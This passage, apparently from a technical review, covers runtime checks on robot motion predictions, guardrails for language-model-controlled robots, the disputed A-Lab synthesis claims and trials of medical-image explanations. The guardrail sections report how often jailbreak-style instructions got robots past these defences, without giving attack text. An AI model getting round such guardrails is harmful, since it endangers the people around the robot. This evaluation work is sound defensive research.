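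The reachability check compares every predicted state with every later one to test whether the robot could move between them in the time available. This makes 528 pairs for a prediction of 32 steps. For example, a hand that starts at rest and accelerates at 5 m/s² covers at most ½ × 5 × 0.2² = 0.1 m in 0.2 s, so a prediction that puts it 0.15 m away after that time is impossible.

Reachability and bounded growth overlap, but engineers can often only approximate the reachable region, and a check that uses the approximation can miss shaking. For example, if the region accounts only for a top speed of 2 m/s, a hand that jumps 3 cm forwards and 3 cm back at alternate steps stays well inside it, even though the hand's acceleration is 6 m/s².

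It is impossible to tell from the path alone whether a movement fits the commands that are supposed to cause it. Or therefore uses a network trained on recorded movements to predict where each command should take the robot and how uncertain that prediction is. If the network predicts 0.22 m, give or take 0.01 m, and the proposed value is 0.25 m, the difference is three times the expected error. A smooth path to the right would fail this condition if the commands pushed the robot left.

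The remaining condition checks whether a forecasting model's predictions agree with each other. Some models can predict 0.2 s ahead either directly or in two steps of 0.1 s. If the direct forecast is 0.22 m and the two-step forecast is 0.27 m, at least one is wrong, even if the hand could reach both positions.

The check divides each measurement by its permitted value and takes the largest ratio as the score:

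S = max(measured value / permitted value).

The check rejects the proposal if S exceeds a threshold, which is 1 when the limits are certain. It also reports which condition had the largest ratio and at which time steps. For the motion that needed 10 m/s², it would report bounded growth, with a score of 4. If a proposal lacks the data for a condition, such as the commands, the check leaves that condition out.

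How much a rejection proves depends on where the limits come from. According to a proof by Or, a motion that fails reachability or bounded growth is impossible, provided that the limits are certified for the machine and the monitored state includes everything that determines its next movement. Every part of a possible motion is also possible, so each state in it must be reachable from every earlier one. Overestimating the reachable region can let impossible motions through, but it never causes the check to reject a possible one.

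The proof does not cover the comparison with learned dynamics, because the network that learned them may be wrong. If engineers take the limits from recorded demonstrations, a rejection means only that the motion is unlike the recordings.

### Testing the check on a pushing task

To test the check, Or used PushT, a public set of recordings in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a flat surface, and took the limits from those recordings. The monitored state had only two coordinates and left out the block's position and its contact with the robot, so the check could not take the block into account.

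He cut the recordings into windows of 32 steps and created invalid versions in six ways:

- adding a smooth bump to the path
- delaying the movement relative to the commands
- changing the speed of part of the movement
- turning part of the movement in a different direction
- reversing and enlarging some commands without changing the path
- adding an oversized push to some commands without changing the path

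The table compares detectors by AUC, the probability that a random invalid window scores higher than a random valid one. Guessing would give 0.5. The last two columns come from a replay test in which each detector either accepted a proposed movement or replaced it with a normal one.

| Detector | AUC | Invalid proposals stopped | Valid proposals interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 0.982 | 89.2% | 4.7% |
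| Prediction error relative to uncertainty | 0.972 | 87.1% | 2.5% |
| Full check | 0.957 | 87.7% | 8.5% |
| Model uncertainty alone | 0.828 | – | – |
| Motion limits alone | 0.592 | – | – |

Prediction error is the distance between the proposed next state and the one the network predicts from the command. The motion limits include only the reachability and bounded growth conditions.

An interruption rate of 8.5% matters more when faults are rare. If one proposal in 100 is invalid, then among 10,000 proposals the full check stops 88 invalid ones and interrupts about 840 valid ones, so nine out of ten alarms are false. A check based on prediction error relative to uncertainty would raise about 250 false alarms while stopping almost the same number of invalid proposals.

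The replayed robot kept 99.8% of its normal progress despite the interruptions, but that figure depends on having a normal movement ready as a replacement. A robot doing a new task may have to stop or plan again.

In the paper, Or describes the PushT limits as empirical, and his results show why the proof does not apply. A network that also received the last four states and commands predicted the motion with less than a quarter of the error, so the two coordinates alone do not determine the next motion. All the faults were artificial, and the tests used no physical robot. He is the paper's only author and the chief executive of STATE16, the company under whose name he published it. Tests by other researchers on faults that real models produce would be stronger evidence.

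### Why the fuller check detected less

The full check did worse than its comparison with learned dynamics did alone, probably because it takes the maximum of its conditions' scores. Any one condition can then trigger a rejection, so false alarms accumulate. If two independent conditions each reject 5% of valid motions, together they reject 9.75%. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes every condition less sensitive. Extra conditions are worthwhile if they catch faults that the others miss, but on PushT the motion limits seem to have added mostly noise.

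The choice of faults contributed to this. Two of the six faults leave the path unchanged, so no limit on motion could detect them. Several of the others keep the path smooth. Motion limits would have done much better on predictions with impossible jumps. In a separate test, Or inserted disagreements between direct and step-by-step forecasts, and the condition designed to detect them caught every one.

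The full check raises more false alarms, but it also reports which condition was violated. An acceleration above the limit might lead an engineer to inspect the planner, while a mismatch between commands and movement might suggest a delayed sensor or a worn motor. A single prediction error gives the engineer less information about the cause. Or measured how well the check detected faults, but not whether knowing the violated condition helped anyone find the cause.

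If an engineer used the prediction error to decide when to stop the robot and the four conditions only to explain the stop, the explanation would be post-hoc. The check would sometimes stop the robot when no condition had exceeded its limit, and even when one had, it would not be the reason for the stop. Or's report is faithful by construction only because the condition it names is the one that caused the rejection, and using the conditions to decide reduced accuracy somewhat on PushT.

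### Checking plans against rules

*Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) distinguishes action safety, which includes avoiding collisions and excessive force, from decision safety, which concerns whether the behaviour is appropriate in its context. A robot that brings a small child a hot drink could fail on decision safety even if all its movements are admissible. Decision safety has become more pressing because many robots now take instructions in ordinary language, which a language model turns into a plan such as "go to the kitchen, pick up the cup".

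Yang, Raman and colleagues (2023), in *Plug in the Safety Chip*, checked such plans with linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events. For example, the instruction "don't pick up the pie before putting the salmon in the freezer" becomes

not holding(pie) until in(salmon, freezer).

A program turns the rules into an automaton, which maps the permitted sequences of actions, and tracks the robot's progress through it. If the next action would make it impossible to satisfy the rules, the program blocks the action. A language model then explains why, and the planner tries again. The automaton determines whether an action is blocked, but the explanation is post hoc, and the language model could get it wrong.

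In simulated household tasks, a planner given the rules only in its prompt followed them in 56% of runs. The safety chip raised this to 94%, and to 100% once experts had checked the translation from English into logic. In a simpler test of moving between rooms, the chip scored 84% without the expert check and 100% with it. On Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, the chip scored 100% with up to ten rules per task, compared with 34% for rules in the prompt.

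The perfect scores are unsurprising, since the program blocks every action that breaks a rule and the experiments assumed correct information about the objects. The results without experts are a better guide to everyday use because they include the specification gap that mistranslated rules create.

Experts can't write rules for every building in advance, so *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) uses a second language model to write them. The system, RoboGuard, starts with three general rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone and avoid hazardous areas. The second model applies these to the robot's current map and writes specific rules in temporal logic, such as a ban on entering a certain area. It never receives the user's command, which makes it harder for a malicious user to influence. An algorithm then checks the robot's plan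 and replaces it if it breaks a rule.

Ravichandran and colleagues prove that the final plan always satisfies the specific rules, whatever the planner proposed. They acknowledge that safety still depends on whether those rules match what the designer meant. The second model sometimes missed a rule, particularly when the danger was subtle, as with a hammer, which could be a tool or a weapon.

The rules also depend on the map. In one test, a user told the robot to find a person and collide with them. The map showed no people, so RoboGuard had no relevant rule and let the robot explore. It added one when the robot detected someone.

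In simulation, RoboGuard reduced the share of unsafe plans carried out from 92.3% to 2.3% when attackers tried to trick the planner into harmful behaviour. The share rose to only 5.2% when attackers had access to the guardrail's internal state and the map. The robot still completed all its safe tasks.

### How the guardrails did in other teams' tests

In *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems*, Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026) found much weaker protection when they tested RoboGuard on 230 commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. RoboGuard accepted 39% of the unsafe commands and only 74.7% of the safe ones. Some commands were risky because they left out information, such as an instruction to bring someone a bottle that didn't say what was in it. Obi and colleagues argue that rule checks catch only what an engineer thought to specify.

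The SafeGate system has a language model list possible hazards, then matches each one to precautions in a library written by people. Fixed rules then decide whether to accept the command, reject it or ask the user for more information. SafeGate accepted none of the unsafe commands and 92.8% of the safe ones. However, the same team wrote both the test and SafeGate, the winning system. SafeGate also asked for more information on only 28.3% of the ambiguous commands.

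*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) compared six existing guardrails in a household simulator, using 300 safe instructions and 300 harmful ones altered to get past the robot's defences. Without a guardrail, 47.7% of the attacks led to the harmful outcome. RoboGuard halved this to 23.9%, well above the 2.3% in its developers' tests.

The table shows three guardrails with very different designs. AgentSpec applies fixed rules, and Llama Guard is a language model trained to classify content as safe or unsafe. In *RoboSafe* (2025), a model writes logical tests that a program runs before each action.

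| Guardrail | Harmful outcomes | Safe instructions blocked | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7% | – | 64.8% |
| AgentSpec | 35.6% | 3.4% | 63.8% |
| Llama Guard, checking plans as text | 21.2% | 21.7% | 53.0% |
| RoboSafe | 5.8% | 91.0% | 11.3% |

RoboSafe prevented the most harm, but mainly by stopping almost everything. A robot that finishes one safe task in nine is of little use.

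As on PushT, more information did not always improve detection. When Llama Guard received the robot's camera image as well as the plan, harmful outcomes rose from 21.2% to 34.1%, while the share of safe instructions blocked fell from 21.7% to 11.7%. The benchmark paper suggests that images of ordinary household scenes may make a harmful instruction look harmless.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes CORE, a later system from the RoboGuard team that needs neither a map nor site-specific rules in advance. CORE uses a model to infer rules from camera images, such as avoiding the area around a wet floor sign. Software marks these areas on a grid of the floor, and a control barrier function keeps the robot out of them.

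CORE behaved correctly in 95% of 60 simulated trials and 86.6% of 30 trials on a real Spot. A filter that only avoided obstacles did so in only 50% of trials in both settings, because it never stopped the robot from entering an area that was free of obstacles but forbidden. CORE failed in some trials because the image model recognised a hazard too late, and in others because the software placed the hazard wrongly on the grid. None of the failures came from the barrier function.

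Because of this weakness, CORE guarantees that at least 90% of journeys will be safe only if the team has correctly estimated how often the system detects hazards. In a separate test on 100 images, the model identified unsafe areas correctly 85% of the time and took about four seconds per image.

### Turning a neural controller into readable rules

All these checks leave the policy itself as hard to understand as before. Policy distillation replaces it with a simpler model trained to copy it, often a decision tree. Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, did this for a neural network that balances a pole on a simulated cart. They gave the tree an extra input called pole urgency:

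urgency = θ + K·ω,

where θ is the angle of the pole, ω is how fast that angle is changing and K is a constant. Take K = 0.2 s as an illustration. A pole that leans 0.05 radians to the right but is swinging left at 0.5 radians per second has an urgency of 0.05 − 0.10 = −0.05. The negative sign means that the controller should already be preparing for a fall to the left. An ordinary decision tree compares one quantity at a time with a threshold, so it would need many small rules to approximate this combination. With urgency as an input, it needs only one.

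The tree checked at most seven conditions before selecting a force, and it kept the pole up for 1,000 steps in all 50 trials, as the network had. But each path through the tree ends in a fixed force, so the tree kept switching abruptly between pushing left and right, whereas the network had varied its force smoothly. On a real machine, the constant switching could cause severe wear.

Fifty successful simulations do not prove that the controller is stable, although Al-Tamari and Kadour claim that the pole's bounded swings prove it. They also report swings of about 0.5 radians in each direction, which conflicts with their rule that a trial fails beyond about 0.21 radians. Their master's seminar project is more useful as an illustration of the method than as evidence of how well it performs.

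A decision tree's output can also vary within a region. *Discovering interpretable piecewise nonlinear model predictive control laws via symbolic decision trees* (Mitrai, 2025) does this by putting a formula at the end of each path. On a chemical reactor, the tree performed about as well as the conventional controller it copied.

Large trees are also hard to read, since a tree seven questions deep can have 128 end points. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) therefore cuts branches from distilled trees, although removing a branch can change what the robot does.

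As with any readable model, the explanation is faithful only if the tree itself controls the robot. A readable tree can still issue a command that exceeds physical limits, so it needs a runtime check or a proof that its commands stay within them. The proof should be easier than for ACAS Xu, because an engineer can check the tree's 128 fixed forces one by one.

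## A robotic chemistry laboratory that judged its own results

The checks on robots and cars decide whether a machine should act. A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, also had to work out what its actions had produced. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes how the lab's software chose recipes for inorganic powders, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and an X-ray instrument measured the products. An algorithm then used the results to choose the next recipes. By the original count, A-Lab made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Other chemists disputed most of these successes and concluded that none of the compounds was new. *Nature* published a correction in January 2026.

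### Computed energies and the choice of experiments

The targets came from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal properties. A compound is stable if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. Szymanski and colleagues accepted only compounds that were stable by this test or missed it by less than 10 meV (thousandths of an electronvolt) per atom. The targets also had to survive contact with air, and their ingredients had to be easy to obtain.

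A lab can know that a compound is stable without knowing how to make it. Heated powders usually pass through intermediate compounds, and each reaction releases some of the available energy. If an intermediate is very stable, little energy remains to drive the last step, which may then be too slow to finish. A-Lab began with up to five recipes per target, proposed by models trained on published syntheses. If none gave a product that was more than half target compound, a second algorithm proposed new recipes. It recorded which pairs of compounds had reacted and favored recipes that avoided intermediates that left little energy.

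In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues follow this process for a calcium iron phosphate, CaFe₂P₂O₉. The first four recipes, heated to 1,100 °C, gave glassy samples with little of the target. At 800 °C, all four formed the same two intermediates, Ca₃(PO₄)₂ and FePO₄. Only 8 meV per atom remained to turn these into the target, so the algorithm proposed two combinations of ingredients that it had not yet tried. One followed the same route as before. The other, a mixture of CaO, Fe₃O₄ and (NH₄)₂HPO₄, formed a different intermediate at 900 °C, which could react with the remaining calcium oxide:

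2 CaFe₃P₃O₁₃ + CaO → 3 CaFe₂P₂O₉.

This step releases 77 meV per atom, nearly ten times as much as the old step. At 1,000 °C the target made up 75% of the product, and A-Lab stopped.

The energies explained why the old route had stalled but did not predict the new one. The algorithm had no data on whether the untried combinations would avoid FePO₄, so the lab had to heat them as a test.

Computed energies helped diagnose failures. Of the 17 targets that A-Lab never made, 11 had a reaction step with a driving force below 50 meV per atom. However, a target's computed stability had no clear relation to whether A-Lab could make it, perhaps because all the targets were close to stable. Some of the energies were also wrong, which is a model gap. The database put LaMnO₃, a compound that chemists make routinely, 120 meV per atom above the most stable alternative. This error made a related target,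 La₅Mn₅O₁₆, look stable, and every attempt to make it produced LaMnO₃ instead.

### How A-Lab identified its products

The layers of atoms in a crystal reflect X-rays strongly only at certain angles. For layers a distance d apart and X-rays of wavelength λ, the angle θ satisfies

λ = 2d sin θ.

X-ray diffraction of a powder produces a pattern of peaks. Their positions depend on the spacings in the crystal, and their heights depend on which atoms sit where.

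For each target, Szymanski and colleagues trained a neural network on simulated patterns of the target and of known compounds containing its elements. The network identified the compounds, or phases, in each new sample. To estimate the network's confidence, the software ran 100 versions of it, each with half its connections switched off at random, and counted how many agreed.

A method called Rietveld refinement then tested the answer. It calculates the pattern that the proposed crystal structures would produce and adjusts quantities such as atomic spacings, particle sizes and the amount of each phase until the calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible. A common measure of the remaining mismatch is

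R_wp = 100 · √( Σ w(y − ŷ)² / Σ w·y² ),

where y is the measured intensity at each angle, ŷ is the calculated intensity and w gives more weight to precise measurements. A second learned program chose what to adjust and received a reward for lowering R_wp. Its training data were eight patterns from samples of a single compound. If the final fit put the target at more than half of the powder, A-Lab counted a success.

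A low R_wp shows that the proposed structures can reproduce the pattern, but other structures might do so equally well. It can even favour the wrong one. Suppose a measured pattern has peaks of heights 100, 80, 60 and 40 and is otherwise flat. Structure A matches all four but predicts a fifth peak of height 5, which isn't there. With equal weights,

R_wp = 100 × 5 / √(100² + 80² + 60² + 40²) = 3.4%.

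Structure B correctly predicts four peaks and no fifth, but a slightly wrong setting makes the tallest peak 90 instead of 100, so B's R_wp is 6.8%. Structure A has the better score, although the absence of the fifth peak may be enough to rule it out. Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024) warn in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* that the answer to a research question can depend on a small peak that hardly affects the overall score, like this one. An expert therefore looks at the whole pattern and asks which other structures need testing.

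Some structures are almost impossible to tell apart even with a perfect fit. X-rays scatter from electrons, and a tin atom has 50 electrons while an antimony atom has 51, so exchanging the two barely changes the pattern.

### The reanalysis

The paper, first titled *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, reported that A-Lab had made 41 compounds on its own and two more with human help. Leeman and colleagues, at Princeton and University College London, examined all 43. They reconstructed the measurements from the published plots and refitted many of them with the same software A-Lab had used, this time including known compounds that could have formed from the same ingredients.

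They sorted the problems into four types. The table covers the 36 samples that Szymanski and colleagues had classed as full successes, and a sample can have more than one problem.

| Problem | Samples |
|---|---|
| The fit is very poor, often with strong peaks unexplained | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The prediction is an ordered version of a known disordered compound, with no evidence of the order | 24 |
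| The compound was already in the standard database of known crystals | 3 |

Only one of the 36, the phosphate with the improved recipe (CaFe₂P₂O₉), had none of these problems. Even that compound exists in nature, as a mineral that other researchers described in 2023, after Szymanski and colleagues had submitted their paper.

The most common problem concerns how atoms share positions in a crystal. In an ordered compound of magnesium and nickel, each metal has its own set of positions, while in a disordered one the two metals occupy the same set at random. The two versions can have the same chemical formula but different magnetic or electrical properties, so chemists treat them as different materials.

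One target, Mg₃NiO₄, should have been ordered, which would have produced an extra peak at about 21 degrees. The measured pattern has no such peak. It matches a disordered mixture of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. The size of the crystal's repeating unit even gives the proportions, because it changes almost linearly from 4.214 ångströms in pure magnesium oxide to 4.172 in pure nickel oxide. The sample measured 4.203, so the nickel share was about

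(4.214 − 4.203) / (4.214 − 4.172) = 0.26.

This is close to the quarter the formula requires. The powder had the right composition but showed no sign of the arrangement that would have made it new.

In other cases, the data could not have settled the question. Order in MgV₄Cu₃O₁₄ would have produced a peak at 9.3 degrees, but A-Lab's scans started at 10 degrees. Five targets were ordered versions of lead antimony oxides that chemists had described in the 1980s.

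Predictions tend to favour ordered structures because the standard calculations need a whole atom at every position and cannot represent a position as half magnesium and half nickel. The stability test also applied at absolute zero, whereas heat favours disorder. In the simplest estimate, mixing two metals evenly and at random lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per shared position, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At 1,000 °C that is 76 meV. In another target, MgTi₂NiO₆, two of the ten atoms could mix, so disorder would lower the free energy by about 15 meV per atom, more than the 10 meV margin in the stability test. The ordered structure could still be more stable if ordering lowered the energy by more than disorder would, but the screening did not compare the two.

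The problem extends beyond A-Lab. *Physics-Grounded Materials Artificial Intelligence for Reliable Materials Discovery* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which Cheetham and colleagues found that many compounds predicted by AI appear to be ordered variants of known structures.

Leeman and colleagues concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known disordered compounds. They accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets as predicted, but other researchers had already reported all three, which left no new materials. They recovered data from plots, which are less precise than the original data, and they do not claim that their fits are definitive. For many samples, they showed that a known compound explains the pattern as well as the target does, but not that the target is absent. They argue that anyone who claims a new material has to rule out the known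 ones.

### The reply and the correction

According to Leeman and colleagues, the A-Lab team at first conceded that the system's analysis did not match human standards. The team maintained that the system could quickly show that a substance can be made, leaving human chemists to refine the synthesis. The team also said that the compounds had been new to A-Lab.

*Nature* published the formal correction on 19 January 2026. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues write that the claims of novelty "were subject to misinterpretation" and meant new to the prediction platform, "not necessarily new to science". They removed the word "novel" from the paper's title. They also removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake, which left 40 reported successes among 57 targets. They then refitted the original measurements by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40. For the other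 four, X-ray diffraction could not distinguish the target from known phases because their patterns were too similar. Reviewers assessed this new analysis after publication.

The current figure is therefore 36 of 57, or 63%. The PubMed Central copy of the article still gives 41 of 58 in its one-sentence summary.

The figures of 36 and three differ largely because they measure different things. The corrected article counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either the ordered target or a partially disordered version, whether or not chemists already knew the compound. Its supplement lists 42 targets that A-Lab reported making or that the team later made by hand, including the four inconclusive ones, and cites an earlier report of the same or a closely related compound for 38 of them. The team has thus conceded most of the critics' case about whether the materials were new.

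Szymanski and colleagues still maintain that the targets were present. They report that in each of the 36 cases, a satisfactory fit is possible only with the target included. Their analysis has the advantage of using the original data, and it addresses the complaint about poor automated fits. It does not show that the samples were pure, and many contained large amounts of by-products. It also uses the same X-ray measurements as before, so it could not add information that those measurements lacked.

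### When the right answer is not on the list

Suppose a laboratory considers two explanations for a pattern, that the sample is the target or that it is a mixture of unreacted ingredients, and assigns them equal probability beforehand. The target would produce the pattern with probability 0.9, and the mixture would produce it with probability 0.01. The probability that the sample is the target is then 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01), or 99%.

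If the list also includes a known disordered compound that fits equally well and, given the recipe, was nine times as likely to form as the target, the target's probability falls to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.01 + 9 × 0.9), or 10%. The measurement and the quality of the fit have not changed. The 99% was calculated correctly, but from a list that left out the most likely explanation.

A physical constraint offers little protection against this mistake because it can only remove impossible candidates from a list, not add a missing one. The ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements in the same amounts, and both can exist, so the constraint wouldn't rule out the wrong one. Running 100 versions of the network doesn't help either if they were all trained on the same list, because they can all give the same wrong answer.

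A-Lab's checks also shared a source, the Materials Project, which supplied the targets, the energies that guided the recipes and the structures used to simulate the targets' diffraction patterns. All three assumed ordered crystal structures, so an error in that assumption would pass through every stage, much like a common-cause failure in a car's planner and checker. The program that fitted the patterns also had a specification gap, because it was rewarded for a close fit rather than a correct identification.

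An identification error can also affect later experiments. A-Lab built up a record of 88 reactions between pairs of compounds and used it to skip recipes whose outcome it could infer. One target, CaTiNiP₂O₉, had 72 possible experiments. The record showed that one ingredient, calcium hydroxide, turns into calcium oxide when heated, which removed 24 of them. A-Lab then found that all the remaining recipes led to one of two sets of intermediates, neither of which reacted further, and it stopped trying to make the target. This saves a lot of work when the record is right. But if A-Lab had misidentified an intermediate, it could have skipped a recipe that would have worked, while giving a clear and physically sensible reason for doing so.

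### What newer laboratory software does differently

Several members of the A-Lab team have since built Dara, a program that looks for competing explanations (Fei, McDermott et al., 2025). It searches combinations of up to five phases that contain the sample's elements. Fifty possible phases give about 2.4 million combinations, so the program first compares peak positions and heights and runs a full refinement only on the promising ones. It keeps adding phases as long as each one improves the fit by at least a set amount, 2% by default.

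Dara then reports every combination that fits well, not only the best. If the laboratory hoped to make a new mixed crystal, the program can compare that explanation with a plain mixture of the known compounds at either end of the composition range. It also groups phases whose patterns are nearly identical, including those that differ only slightly in the ordering of their atoms, and lists the whole group so that a user would see that the measurement cannot distinguish them.

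The list can still be incomplete because Dara keeps the search manageable by discarding phases whose computed energy is more than 100 meV per atom above the most stable alternative. Given the energy that Szymanski and colleagues reported for LaMnO₃, this physical constraint would exclude it from the list, even though it is a real compound that A-Lab made repeatedly.

*MatDiffract* (2026) describes a program that also uses refinement to choose among candidates. It ranks them by how well they fit the whole pattern, by the remaining mismatch and by peak positions. Its developers tested it on 875 measured single-phase patterns.

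Language models now run such analyses too. *AutoXRD* (Wu and Sun, 2026) lets a language model propose each step of a refinement, while fixed rules decide whether to accept the result. The rules reject a step that introduces a physical violation, raises R_wp by more than 2% or leaves noticeably more peaks unexplained. They also forbid the model to adjust certain quantities together when the data cannot separate their effects.

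For each of these steps, the model must predict what should change. If it attributes shifted peaks to a misaligned instrument, it must predict how much a correction will reduce the shift. The program then measures the shift, and a better overall fit is not enough if the prediction fails. This tests whether the stated reason is true of the sample and the instrument, which a written explanation alone usually doesn't do. It doesn't test whether that reason led the model to propose the step.

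Wu and Sun gave ten language models 100 questions about diffraction and 34 complete analyses of measured patterns. The models averaged 61.9 out of 100 on the questions and 53.7 on the analyses. The best model overall, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 81.1. The models were relatively good at deciding whether to accept a finished result and weaker at choosing the next step, measuring the amount of each phase and doing Rietveld refinement. Removing any of the system's six main components lowered performance. In Wu and Sun's formal description, however, each problem comes with a set of candidate structures. The rule about unexplained peaks can expose a missing compound that has peaks of its own, but not one whose pattern nearly matches a candidate's.

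Separating such candidates takes a different kind of measurement. After the synthesis of CaCr₂P₂O₉ failed, Szymanski and colleagues used an electron microscope with an X-ray detector to measure the elements in the product. They found 0.37 phosphorus atoms per metal atom, compared with 0.66 in the starting mixture. More than two fifths of the phosphorus had evaporated in the furnace, which explained why no recipe had worked.

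Measuring the elements in a sample would not have settled the dispute about order, because the ordered and disordered versions of a compound contain the same elements. It also gives only an average if the powder is a mixture. Neutrons can help because they scatter from atomic nuclei and can distinguish some metals that are hard to tell apart with X-rays. Leeman and colleagues cite a study that used neutrons to detect slight ordering of nickel and cobalt in a phosphate. An autonomous laboratory would have to identify which measurement could distinguish between its remaining explanations and then obtain it. Fei and colleagues designed Dara to work with measurements of composition, but describe that integration as a future step.

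## Explanations of medical image models given after the decision

A chest X-ray, like A-Lab's diffraction patterns, may fit several causes. Developers of medical AI often supply a heat map of the image with the model's answer. Regulators have called for explanations partly so that doctors can catch a model's mistakes.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested whether heat maps serve this purpose. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each case included symptoms, test results and a chest X-ray, and the clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was a cause. Two cases came without AI predictions, three with predictions from a standard model, and three with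 predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps with the predictions and the other 231 to see the predictions alone.

One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that the heat maps for biased models clearly highlighted irrelevant features, such as the low bone density of old age. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how the models' predictions changed that accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals.

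| Model | Predictions only | Predictions with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

With the biased models, the heat maps improved accuracy by 2.3 points, but the interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the true effect could be zero or large enough to offset almost two thirds of the damage. The study therefore gives no good reason to rely on heat maps against a biased model, though it doesn't prove that they are useless.

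Like the cart that had learned to brake at yellow tape, the biased model relied on an irrelevant feature, and here the explanation highlighted that feature. To benefit from the explanation, a clinician had to notice that the highlighted area was bone, realise that bone density is not a sign of pneumonia and discount the prediction. Many were not looking for such a fault. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* reports that 66.7% of the participants did not know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics. The cases were presented in a survey, and clinicians treating real patients could take more time or ask a colleague.

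### What later trials found

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations raised it. Only six directly measured whether explanations kept clinicians from accepting wrong answers. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

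Some of the better studies separate the effect of the heat map from that of the prediction. In one, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy on their own, 87.7% with AI predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The gain from adding heat maps was not statistically significant. In another, 28 clinicians assessing breast cancer did worse as the explanations became more detailed. In the largest experiment the review discusses, with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, heat maps did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions either. People had designed those heat maps by hand, so the result was not due to a faulty explanation algorithm.

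Studies of actual hospital work have produced conflicting results. Carlile and colleagues gave 45 emergency physicians predictions and heat maps for COVID-19 X-rays during routine shifts in 2020, and the physicians did not change their diagnoses. A study at three other centres found a significant improvement.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, show that an explanation can help on average and still make errors worse. They asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanomas from harmless moles. Each person judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong on two of them. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points.

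| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With a heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With reasons written by a language model | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The explanations that helped most when the AI was right also did the most harm when it was wrong. People's accuracy improved overall because they followed an AI that was right five times out of six. If it had been right only half the time and people had reacted in the same way, every version would have lowered their accuracy. In a separate test, 153 primary care physicians named skin diseases from photographs, and the AI's predictions improved their accuracy most when shown without any of the three explanations.

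*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reports a clearer benefit. The 76 dermatologists in the study reached an average accuracy of 79.9% with plain predictions and 82.7% with explanations. Thirty-four improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. However, they had seen the same images in the first phase, so practice may account for part of the gain. The explanations also differed from an ordinary heat map, because the team had trained the model on explanations that dermatologists had marked up.

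Written reasons may help specialists too. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) found that radiologists were 7.2 points more accurate when the AI explained its diagnosis than when it gave the diagnosis alone. The effect was not significant in cases where every version of the AI was equally right or wrong.

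Ud Din and colleagues consider explanations that compare cases or use clinical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks, more promising than heat maps. In one trial with 16 clinicians, showing similar past cases raised accuracy from 78.8% to 80.9%. In another, with ten clinicians, presenting evidence for and against a diagnosis also improved accuracy. These trials are small, but a plausible reason their results differ from the melanoma study's is that Xu and colleagues showed only images with the same label as the prediction, which gave people little reason to question it.

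Doctors' wish for explanations is a poor guide to whether explanations protect them from trusting false diagnoses. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) surveyed 33 physicians, 88% of whom thought it important that AI explains its diagnosis. Half of the participants trusted false diagnoses across all the explanation methods tested.

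### How the methods assign credit

Grad-CAM, one of the most common heat maps, works from a late layer of the network. This layer contains many coarse grids, and the values in each grid are high wherever a particular visual pattern appears. For each grid, Grad-CAM calculates how much the score for the diagnosis would rise if the grid's values rose slightly, and averages this into a weight α. The heat at any position is then

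heat = max(0, α₁A₁ + α₂A₂ + …),

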